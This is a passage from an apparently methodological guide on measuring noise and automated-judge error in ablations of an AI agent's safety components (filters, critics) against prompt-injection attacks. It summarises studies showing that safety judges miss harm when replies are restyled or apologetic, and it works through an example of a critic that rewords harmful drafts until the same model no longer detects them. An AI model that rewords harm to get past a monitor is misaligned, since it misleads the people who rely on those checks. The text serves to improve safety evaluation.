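Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these quantities using question-level results for many models on many tests, mostly of math and coding. Comparing every model with every other gave more than 100,000 pairs. For tests with several answers per question, Wang split the variance of each paired difference into the part due to variation between questions and the part due to variation between repeated answers.

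With one answer per question, the paired standard error, which measures the total noise, is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the model's accuracy. For the shop, where p is about 7.5%, this formula gives 1.9 points, the same as the middle row of the overlap table. With that standard error, the critic's 3-point effect would have a p-value of about 0.11.

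Wang also found that paired run-to-run noise usually exceeds paired item noise. On MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of that from repeated answers. Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a paired comparison much more sensitive. Wang's example is HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, for models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
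| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Another of Wang's examples is closer to an ablation. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model that were trained differently from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training). An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. Pairing gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.09), and pairing plus averaging over five consecutive checkpoints gave 3.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.0005). The five checkpoints are slightly different models, not repeated runs of one, so the averaging also smoothed out fluctuations in training.

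Running each attack five times in each arm would cut the standard error from 1.9 to about 1.1 points if the shop's noise split as it did on MATH500, where the item part was half the size of the run-to-run part. The study would then detect a true 3-point effect about 75% of the time, compared with about 20% for the unpaired, single-run comparison.

Safety components may not follow the same pattern. All of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct. A filter with a fixed cutoff gives nearly the same verdict on the same message every time, and it may stop some kinds of attack completely and others not at all. In that case, item noise remains after pairing. Wang also found that item noise dominated on one coding test at a temperature of 0.2. Developers can find out which kind of noise dominates in their own pipeline by running a few dozen items several times in both arms.

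Another limit of averaging is that enough runs will make a small difference statistically significant even if the difference doesn't matter. Wang gives the example of one model that is right 60% of the time on every true-or-false question and another that is right 61% of the time. If each model answers by majority vote over many samples, both score 100%.

### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured run-to-run noise in a safety test. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each received 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature. A judge model labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

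At temperature zero, an average of 7.8% of prompts received different labels across the five runs, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Some of this variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical responses. The models' text also varied at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same response in all five runs for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

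The instability was concentrated in certain topics. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable by Larsen's criterion (fewer than 16 of 20 responses had the same label), while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. A pipeline tested mostly on borderline requests will therefore vary more from run to run than one tested on flagrant ones.

Larsen also calculated how often a single response would misclassify a prompt, treating the most common label among all 20 responses as correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was about 7.5% across four temperatures combined. With the temperature fixed and five responses as the reference, it was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at 1.0. Larsen did not report this rate for the other three models.

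A 7.5% error rate on individual prompts shifts the overall compliance rate by much less than 7.5 points, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. With 876 prompts, the overall rate has a run-to-run standard error of less than one point. With 200 prompts, the standard error could be as high as 1.9 points, which is a serious problem for a developer trying to measure a 3-point effect. Identifying which particular prompts get through requires repeated runs, whatever the size of the test.

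### Three common errors

Some researchers fix the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, and treat the result as exact. Even if the server then repeats its output perfectly, that output is still only one draw. A fixed seed also doesn't make two arms comparable, because once the critic adds a sentence, the same random numbers select different words. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten differently worded requests for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times each. Differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 33.7% of the variance in how many there were. With only one response per prompt from each model, the researchers would have mistaken this variation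 for differences between models or prompts.

Another error is to count repeated runs as separate items. Five runs on each of 200 attacks give 1,000 results, but these are not independent, because runs on the same attack tend to agree. If K is the number of runs per item and ρ is the variance between items as a share of the total variance, the true variance of the average is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times the variance calculated by assuming independence. With five runs and ρ between 0.5 and 0.8, a confidence interval based on that assumption is about half to three fifths of its proper width.

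An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found values of ρ in that range for agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent made the intervals half as wide as they should have been. With the correct calculation, 24 of 25 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart. Analysts can avoid this error by averaging each arm's runs on each item, taking the difference between the arms, and computing the standard error from those per-item differences.

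Many reports give only the spread between runs. One entry on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard scores 83.8% ± 1.2 after five runs of each of the 89 tasks. If ρ is again between 0.5 and 0.8, the choice of tasks contributes a standard error of roughly 3 points, which the ±1.2 leaves out. Wang criticizes the benchmark's original paper for basing its intervals on run-to-run noise alone, and Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes the margins for the current 66-task version as reflecting only that noise.

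A margin based only on runs is appropriate when only the tested tasks matter. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing changes to coding agents cheaply, states that it measures only run-to-run randomness and limits its score to comparing two versions on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs such a comparison needs. If scores from full benchmark runs have a standard deviation of σ, each arm needs about 16σ²/d² runs to detect a true difference of d with 80% power. At their median σ of 1.5 points, that is 9 runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain. These numbers apply only to the same 500 tasks. The shop's next attacker will probably send a message that is not among the 200, so the margin around the critic's effect must also include item noise.

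## Prompt wording and other settings the experimenter fixes

The shop's developers wrote one prompt for the critic and used it on all 200 attacks. They could have phrased the same instructions in dozens of other ways and had no strong reason to prefer this one. They also chose a chat template (the markup that separates the customer's words from the shop's instructions), a quantization level (how coarsely the software rounds the model's stored numbers to save memory) and a harness (the software that gives an agent's model its tools, trims its conversation history and carries out its actions). *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) describes such settings in hospitals, where the same model runs under vendor defaults, institutional templates and local tweaks.

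Such choices can change a result substantially. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that one measured attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on reasonable implementation choices. That 14-point range is larger than the 9-point change in the shop's rate from removing the input filter, its most effective component.

### Why more attacks do not help

If a wording makes the agent slightly easier to fool, it does so throughout the test, and adding attacks does not average that out. With N items and V wordings, the variance of an average score is roughly

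(item variance + run-to-run variance) / N + wording variance / V

With a single wording, V is 1, and the last term stays at its full size no matter how many attacks the developers add. Adding attacks narrows their confidence interval around the result for that one wording.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran simulations using model-graded comparisons of chatbot answers. Messing measured how often a 95% interval based on one judge and one wording of the grading instructions contained the average over three judges and five wordings. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average only 78% of the time.

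### A setting can move the score without moving the effect

For an ablation, the important question is whether the component effect changes with the setting. In this invented example, the developers reword the main model's instructions and measure the attack success rate with and without the critic:

| Main model's instructions | Without critic | With critic | Critic's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
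| Original | 9% | 6% | 3 points |
| Friendlier tone | 14% | 11% | 3 points |
| Reminder to check that the order exists | 6.5% | 6% | 0.5 points |

The friendlier tone raises both rates by 5 points. Anyone who quotes the shop's attack success rate has a problem, but the ablation gives the same answer as before. The reminder hardly changes the full pipeline's rate, yet it removes most of the critic's effect, because the main model now catches what the critic used to catch. This is a component-by-prompt interaction, and it threatens the ablation. (As with the two filters, the scale matters. The friendlier tone leaves the critic's effect unchanged in points but not as a ratio.)

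In symbols, the expected score of arm a under wording v is

μ(a) + φ(v) + γ(a, v)

where μ(a) is the arm's average over wordings, φ(v) is the shift that wording v causes in every arm, and γ(a, v) is the extra shift in arm a alone. Subtracting one arm from the other cancels φ(v) and leaves the difference between the two γ terms.

The cancellation works only if both arms use the same wording. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) states the same requirement for test conditions in general. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) found that researchers who proposed new prompting methods often compared them with older methods tested on different templates. It concluded that a lucky template probably explains many of the reported gains.

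When a prompt belongs to the component being ablated, the effect of its wording can't cancel out between arms. The critic's prompt exists only in the arm that has a critic, so any change it makes to the score also changes the critic's effect. Filters can also be sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that paraphrasing a reply changes the safety scores that guard models give it, especially when the models are smaller. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) proposes measuring a guardrail's flip rate, the share of cases in which its verdict changes after a developer adds retrieved documents that don't alter whether the text is safe. A shop that adds document search after its ablation would need to measure its filters' flip rate before relying on the earlier result for them.

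### How much wording matters

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and capital letters, could move one model's accuracy by up to 76 points. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of paraphrased instructions and called for evaluating models with many prompts instead of one.

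Later models are less sensitive to prompt wording, but it still affects them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered test questions in ways that leave the right answer unchanged, such as typos, stray quotation marks and paraphrases. Average accuracy fell by as much as 21%, and a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Paraphrasing, the alteration closest to a developer's choice of wording, did little harm to most models. On average over six multiple-choice tests, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by 1.2 points or less for seven of the eight models, and by 5.7 points for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning.

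Romanou and colleagues also report that the alterations account for about half of the variance in most open models' results and more than a quarter in the commercial models'. These shares describe single answers, so they include flips in opposite directions that would cancel in an average score. The researchers also ran each version only once, so their estimates include run-to-run noise, and they call them upper bounds.

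Evidence on interactions is scarcer, but Sclar and colleagues found them when comparing two sizes of LLaMA-2. A lead of at least 2 points in one prompt format became a deficit of at least 2 points in another about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both contradictory results were statistically significant on 1,000 samples, so a larger test would only have made each result look more certain.

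Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, measured an effect closer to that of a component. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions in six African languages. After each correct answer, a follow-up message named a wrong option, and in half of the conditions it also told the model to verify the question independently. The instruction to verify lowered the share of answers that switched to the wrong option by an average of 17.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 16.1 to 18.8. The reductions for the three families of follow-up wording were 13.8, 11.5 and 27.0 points. All three fall outside the interval because it accounts for variation from the choice of questions but not from the choice of wording.

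Awuni and colleagues also found that stating that the wrong option was correct, rather than suggesting it, raised switching by 30.4 points. The interval was 28.4 to 32.3 when they resampled only the questions, and 20.7 to 42.0 when they also resampled the three families of wordings. They acknowledge that three families are too few to show much about all possible wordings. But both effects kept their direction in every family, so the claim that verification helps is much safer than any estimate of how much it helps.

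### Rigid scoring exaggerates the problem

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many tests score a model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the answer options or by searching its output for an exact string, rather than by the meaning of its answer. A correct answer in an unexpected form then counts as wrong, and different prompts elicit different forms.

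To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a judge model that checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On the science test ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under the rules and 0.005 with the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 under the rules to 0.92 with the judge. A judge was not always necessary, since a script that recognized equivalent expressions gave about equally stable results on a set of math problems.

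Messing found a clear case of the same problem in a multiple-choice test. One of the five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer answers and many were cut off. After Messing excluded that prompt, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

In an ablation, this kind of scoring can create a spurious interaction between a component and the prompt wording. Suppose the shop's script recognizes a refusal only if the reply begins with "I can't". A critic that adds a polite opening sentence would then appear to increase the number of successful attacks, except under a prompt that forbids opening sentences.

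Even with better scoring, results on individual items can depend on the prompt's wording. Human annotators graded answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 of Hua and colleagues' templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A developer who wants to know which attacks get through therefore needs to try each one under several wordings, as well as in repeated runs.

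### Harnesses

Reported differences between harnesses are sometimes large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini between two harnesses on the same bug-fixing tasks. Testers may have caused part of such gaps by connecting one harness to the benchmark badly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

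In their own experiment, Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier experiments lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning in the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, their 90% intervals ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of 12 comparisons.

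The exceptions depended on the model. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, whose responses often hit an output limit that OpenCode does not work around. With a DeepSeek model on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led one of the other harnesses by 14 points. A team that tested a new harness on only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how it performs with the other.

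*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and also found interactions of several points between model and harness. Kimi-K3 in the Claude Code harness scored about 7 points lower than the averages for that model and harness would predict. These estimates depend on which models are tested. Leaving out one model reduced another pairing's apparent advantage from 4.6 points to 1.9. Harness choice still matters less than model choice overall. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses.

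Whether any of this counts as error depends on the claim. Hardy and colleagues calculated the reliability of agent rankings, which is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For fixed pairs of model and harness it was 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the benchmark. For the models themselves, whatever harness they run in, it was 0.15 to 0.84. If a ranking rests on n harnesses, then as the number of tasks grows without limit the reliability of the model ranking approaches

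model variance / (model variance + model-by-harness variance / n)

and since most of their benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, infinitely many tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097.

The shop can likewise treat its harness and prompts as fixed when it decides whether to keep its critic. Anyone who claims that critics make customer-service agents safer in general needs evidence from several harnesses and wordings. The shop will also need some of this evidence, because it will edit its prompts long before it replaces the critic.

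### Messing's total evaluation error

Messing offers a way to find out which settings matter before paying for a large study. The method, called total evaluation error, adapts generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to measure the reliability of tests. It starts with a mixed model, a statistical model that combines random draws with deliberate choices. Each result is a sum:

score = overall average + item + wording + temperature + model + interactions between pairs of these + leftover error + repeat noise

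Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random draws from all those the experimenter might have used, but treats temperature and model (the judge, or the tested model if there is no judge) as deliberate choices.

The experimenter first runs a small pilot in which every item meets every wording and every judge, with a few repeats. Standard software then estimates a variance for each term in the sum. An average over N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats has a variance of

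σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × wording)/NV + σ²(item × judge)/NM + σ²(wording × judge)/VM + σ²(leftover)/NVM + σ²(repeat)/NVMR

plus two small terms for temperature. The experimenter can now enter any affordable values of N, V, M and R and choose the design with the smallest projected standard error. Repeats appear only in the last term, so they usually help least.

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, where Messing is a contractor. The 141 items were responses from four models to hazardous prompts, and three judges labeled each response safe or unsafe.

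| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
| --- | --- |
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within hazard categories | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | under 0.5% |

Prompt wording on its own therefore had little effect. The wording-by-judge share means that a wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient. These differences largely cancel across a panel, but not for a developer who uses a single judge. Compared with one prompt and one judge, using three of each cut the projected standard error by 49% and required nine times as many gradings. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many gradings as the single-prompt, single-judge design. The items were finished responses, and only the wording of the grading instructions varied, so the result doesn't show that rewording a critic's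 prompt would have as little effect.

Wording also had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with an answer key and no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and all the prompt terms together for 2.7%, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. Messing then simulated different ways to allocate the same number of model calls. In the projection, the best plan was to add questions until the pool of 200 ran out and then, because no questions were left, to add wordings. With larger numbers of calls, this plan had roughly half the error of one that used a single wording throughout.

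Harnesses mattered more in Messing's reanalysis of results for 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of models with neighboring ranks, but they separate none once they include the variation between harnesses.

### Spreading an ablation over several wordings

Messing's projections concern the precision of an average score. The shop needs the same calculation for the difference between two arms, where the variance is roughly

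(paired standard error)² + σ²(critic × wording) / V

Suppose the critic's true effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the paired standard error for 200 attacks is 1.9 points, as in the middle row of the earlier overlap table.

| Design | Standard error of the critic's effect |
| --- | --- |
| 200 attacks, 1 wording | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 attacks, 1 wording | 2.2 points |
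| Unlimited attacks, 1 wording | 2.0 points |
| 200 attacks, 50 under each of 4 wordings | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 attacks, 250 under each of 4 wordings | 1.3 points |

Dividing the original 200 attacks among four wordings takes no extra requests and works about as well as collecting 800 new attacks. The developers should write the wordings before seeing any results, and use the same ones in both arms wherever both have the prompt.

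A pilot can show whether the 2-point assumption is realistic, but the developers must allow for noise, as Liu and Han did with their reruns. Suppose four wordings, each tested on its own 200 attacks, give effects of 1, 2, 4 and 5 points. Noise alone could explain this apparently strong interaction, because the standard deviation of the four effects is 1.8 points, about what a standard error of 1.9 points would produce if the wording made no difference.

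A less demanding check is to compare the range of scores across wordings with the range across designs. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) does this for agents that imitate the participants in behavioral studies. With DeepSeek V3.2 on one study, scores differed by at most 1.3 points across three wordings of the same design and by 8.1 points across four designs, so wording is unlikely to explain the gap between designs. With Mistral Nemo on the same study, the ranges were 2.4 and 3.2 points, so a different wording might well have changed which design ranked first.

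## Errors made by automated judges

After each of the 200 attacks, the shop's developers have to decide whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. If the attacker wanted a refund, the developers can check the refund log. If the attacker wanted text, such as another customer's address, checking means reading the agent's reply, which developers usually leave to an automated judge.

### From text to verdict

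A judge receives the request, the reply and instructions that define harm. When the judge is a general-purpose model, it writes its verdict as text, which a script then parses. Specialized judges such as Llama Guard output a label directly. Others, such as StrongREJECT, give a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose the cutoff above which a reply counts as harmful.

Two rates describe how well the verdicts match those of careful human readers. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and the rest are its misses. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless, and the rest are its false alarms. If p is the true rate of harmful replies, the rate that the judge reports is, on average,

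q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

### How judge errors distort a component effect

Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms. Subtracting one arm's q from the other's gives

measured effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true effect

The factor in brackets, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. One judge, from the HarmBench project, missed 12% of the harmful replies and flagged 22% of the harmless ones, so its J is 0.66. With that judge, the critic's 3-point effect would shrink to 2 points. Because the effect would be smaller and the false alarms would add noise, an unpaired study would need about 7,900 attacks per arm for 80% power, compared with 1,200 for a perfect judge.

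Errors that differ between arms are worse, because they can make a component that does nothing appear to work. Suppose 20% of replies are harmful with or without a critic, and the judge never flags a harmless reply. Without the critic, the judge misses 10% of the harmful replies, so the measured rate is 18%. The critic rewrites replies in a smoother style, which raises the miss rate to 34% and lowers the measured rate to 13.2%. The critic would then appear to have cut harmful replies by 27%.

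A larger test makes this false effect look more certain. The 4.8-point difference has a p-value of about 0.18 with 200 attacks per arm and about 0.00003 with 2,000.

The same mechanism can hide a real benefit. If a critic cuts the true rate of harmful replies from 20% to 15% but also makes those replies easier to recognize, so that the judge's miss rate falls from 34% to 10%, the measured rate rises from 13.2% to 13.5%.

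### Evidence that judges respond to style

The jump from 10% to 34% is as large as one that Eiras and colleagues measured. They had a model rewrite their 100 replies as bullet points, news and stories, and a human annotator confirmed that almost none of the rewrites changed whether a reply was harmful. On the stories, the HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard's fell from 4% to 2%.

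The paper omits error bars because the judges ran at temperature zero, but that doesn't remove the noise from the choice of test items. With only 50 harmful replies, the HarmBench judge's 24-point rise has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 40 points if the two styles are treated as separate samples. The rise is very probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how well 11 models from five families could pick the safer of two replies, using 2,303 pairs. In one test, each pair consisted of a reply and the same reply with an apology in front, so the right verdict was always a tie. The apology shifted preferences by up to 98%, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time.

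That figure comes from nearly identical replies, which give a judge little else to compare. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added apologies to one side of ordinary pairs from two different models, the win rate moved by at most 15 points. That is still far larger than the gain most critics could produce, and critics often add apologies. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

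In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), high overall agreement between an automated judge and human raters concealed an error concentrated in one control arm. Two people relabeled 97 replies and agreed with the judge on 94.8% of them. In that arm, the judge's labels gave an attack success rate of 32.3%, but the human raters found far less harm.

### Near-chance accuracy, on a selected sample

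The most pessimistic audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which attacked four open models with five methods and collected 6,642 human labels. It then compared four judges with those labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time. Many of the accuracies were close to 50%. For harmful requests with no attack, the HarmBench judge classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs correctly and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

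The errors also changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which generates many replies and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, had the highest success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by its judge's precision (the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed as harmful).

People labeled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, because labeling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. They confirmed 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, or 22%. This measures StrongREJECT's precision but not its sensitivity, since nobody looked for harmful outputs it had missed. Multiplying the attack success rates by precision corrects for false positives but not for missed harmful outputs, so the corrected rates are probably too low.

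The selection also made the test unusually hard for the other four judges. StrongREJECT had already mistaken every harmless output in it for a harmful one, whereas most failed attacks in an ordinary test end in a plain refusal that any judge can recognize. The near-chance accuracy applies to these doubtful cases, and a judge would probably do much better on all of the shop's transcripts. But the result of an ablation often depends on the doubtful cases, because a critic that softens a reply without fixing it produces more of them.

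### Disagreement across kinds of harm

The type of harm also matters. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 356 English questions with answers, along with translations into five other languages. Of the 356 questions, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar topics.

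Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha for whether an English answer was safe was 0.60 in the violence group and −0.04 in the advice group. The judges still gave matching verdicts on the advice answers 74% of the time, because most of them called nearly everything safe. Reporting only the 74% would make these verdicts look fairly reliable, even though agreement was no better than chance.

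Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the financial advice answers unsafe, while the other judges did not. A pipeline's measured harm rate on financial advice can therefore depend almost entirely on the choice of judge. The study had no human labels, so its results can't show which judge was right.

### Correcting the measured rate

If developers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for q to recover the true rate:

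p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and provides a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Developers estimate those rates from a sample that people have also labeled.

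In the example, specificity is 1. The arm without the critic gives 0.18 / 0.90 = 20%, and the arm with it gives 0.132 / 0.66 = 20%, so the false effect disappears.

The false effect disappears only if each arm is corrected with its own sensitivity. Suppose the developers measure sensitivity only on replies from the arm without the critic, and use that value, 0.90, for both arms. The corrected estimate for the critic's arm is then 14.7%, and the false effect grows from 4.8 to 5.3 points. If they instead pool labels from both arms and use the average sensitivity of 0.78, it grows to 6.2 points. Dividing by J enlarges any difference between the arms, whether it is a true effect that the judge has shrunk or an error from assuming equal sensitivity.

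Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a severe case from a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but dividing by a J near zero magnified the noise so much that the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

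Fiedler recommends reporting J for each arm and the difference between them, with intervals. A shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction produced a seemingly clear 9-point gap between the models with one judge.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to verdicts on 65,704 pairs of review items, using a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 estimated from 164 labeled pairs. The paper states that this assumes constant error rates across all the pairs, an assumption that a critic is likely to break.

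### Prediction-powered estimation

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same human labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The judge grades every reply, people grade a random sample, and the estimate is

judge's rate on all replies + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

The term in brackets measures the judge's average error in that arm, regardless of its cause. For the arm with the critic, the estimate is 13.2% + (20% − 13.2%) = 20%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies the idea to AI evaluation, and a refinement called PPI++ that adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get.

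*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. For example, suppose that in each arm the judge alone grades 1,000 replies, and people and the judge both grade another 250.

| Method | Expected estimate of the critic's effect (truth: 0) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
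| Judge alone | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Correction with pooled error rates | 6.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Correction with separate error rates | 0 | 3.1 points |
| PPI in each arm | 0 | 2.4 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.6 points |

The methods with the smallest standard errors are the wrong ones because they leave out the uncertainty about the judge. Including that uncertainty makes the interval wider.

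Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the labeled sample has a different share of harmful replies than the test set, provided the judge mislabels harmful and harmless replies at the same rates in both. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs a labeled sample with the same mix of replies as the test set. In an ablation, developers can meet both conditions by drawing the labeled sample at random from each arm's replies, and PPI is then usually the better choice.

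A sample chosen by the judge's verdict needs reweighting before either method applies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) had people check 100 replies that its judge had labeled safe and 100 labeled unsafe. They agreed with the judge on 93%, and 13 of the 14 errors were harmful replies labeled safe. The paper concludes that its harm rates are mild underestimates, but if 13% of all replies labeled safe were harmful, a method with a measured harm rate of 10% would have a true rate of about 22%.

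In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends that developers label at least 30 random items per arm, use the same items in every arm for a paired comparison, and tune the judge's prompt on other data. Arawjo also recommends applying the correction even when the judge and people seem to agree closely. In simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers conventionally call "almost perfect".

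The saving in human labor is often modest. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, m labels among N judged items are worth about

m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

labels without a judge. With 30 labels, 300 judged items and ρ² = 0.4, that is 47. Arawjo advises against using a judge at all if ρ² is below 0.2.

### Panels of judges

Messing found that the choice of judge contributed more variance than any other source in a safety benchmark, which is a good reason to use several. If three judges each miss 10% of harmful replies, a majority vote misses only 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still misses 10% when they all miss the same replies.

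Judges appear to share many of their errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. One judge's accuracy was 54% overall but 17% on outputs that the other three had all misjudged. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with a panel of three models chosen partly for their opposing biases. This panel was more robust than their others, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected its verdicts.

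Arawjo shows how a careful team could still be misled by automated judges. Six models from six providers graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their scores were averaged. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with human raters was 0.66, which is conventionally considered "substantial". The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another, and averaging did not remove this bias because the models shared it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which used the 30 human labels per topic to correct the panel's scores, gave p = 0.31.

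### One model as both critic and judge

If the same model is both critic and judge, the judge will almost certainly make different errors in the arms with and without the critic. The critic removes the harm that the model can recognize, so the remaining harm is the kind the model misses as a judge.

Suppose 20% of drafts are harmful and the model always detects the same 90% of them. As a critic, it sends those back for revision. Half of the revisions remove the harm, and the other half only reword it until the model no longer detects it. The true rate of harmful outputs with the critic is then 11%, made up of the 2% that the model missed and the 9% in which the harm was only reworded.

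| | Without critic | With critic | Apparent reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True harmful rate | 20% | 11% | 45% |
| Same model as judge | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| Unrelated judge that misses a random 10% | 18% | 9.9% | 45% |

The critic in this example is useful, but its measured benefit is more than double its true benefit. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct the result, because the judge's sensitivity in the critic's arm is zero and the formula divides by zero. PPI still works, because people who label a random sample of that arm's replies will find the 11%.

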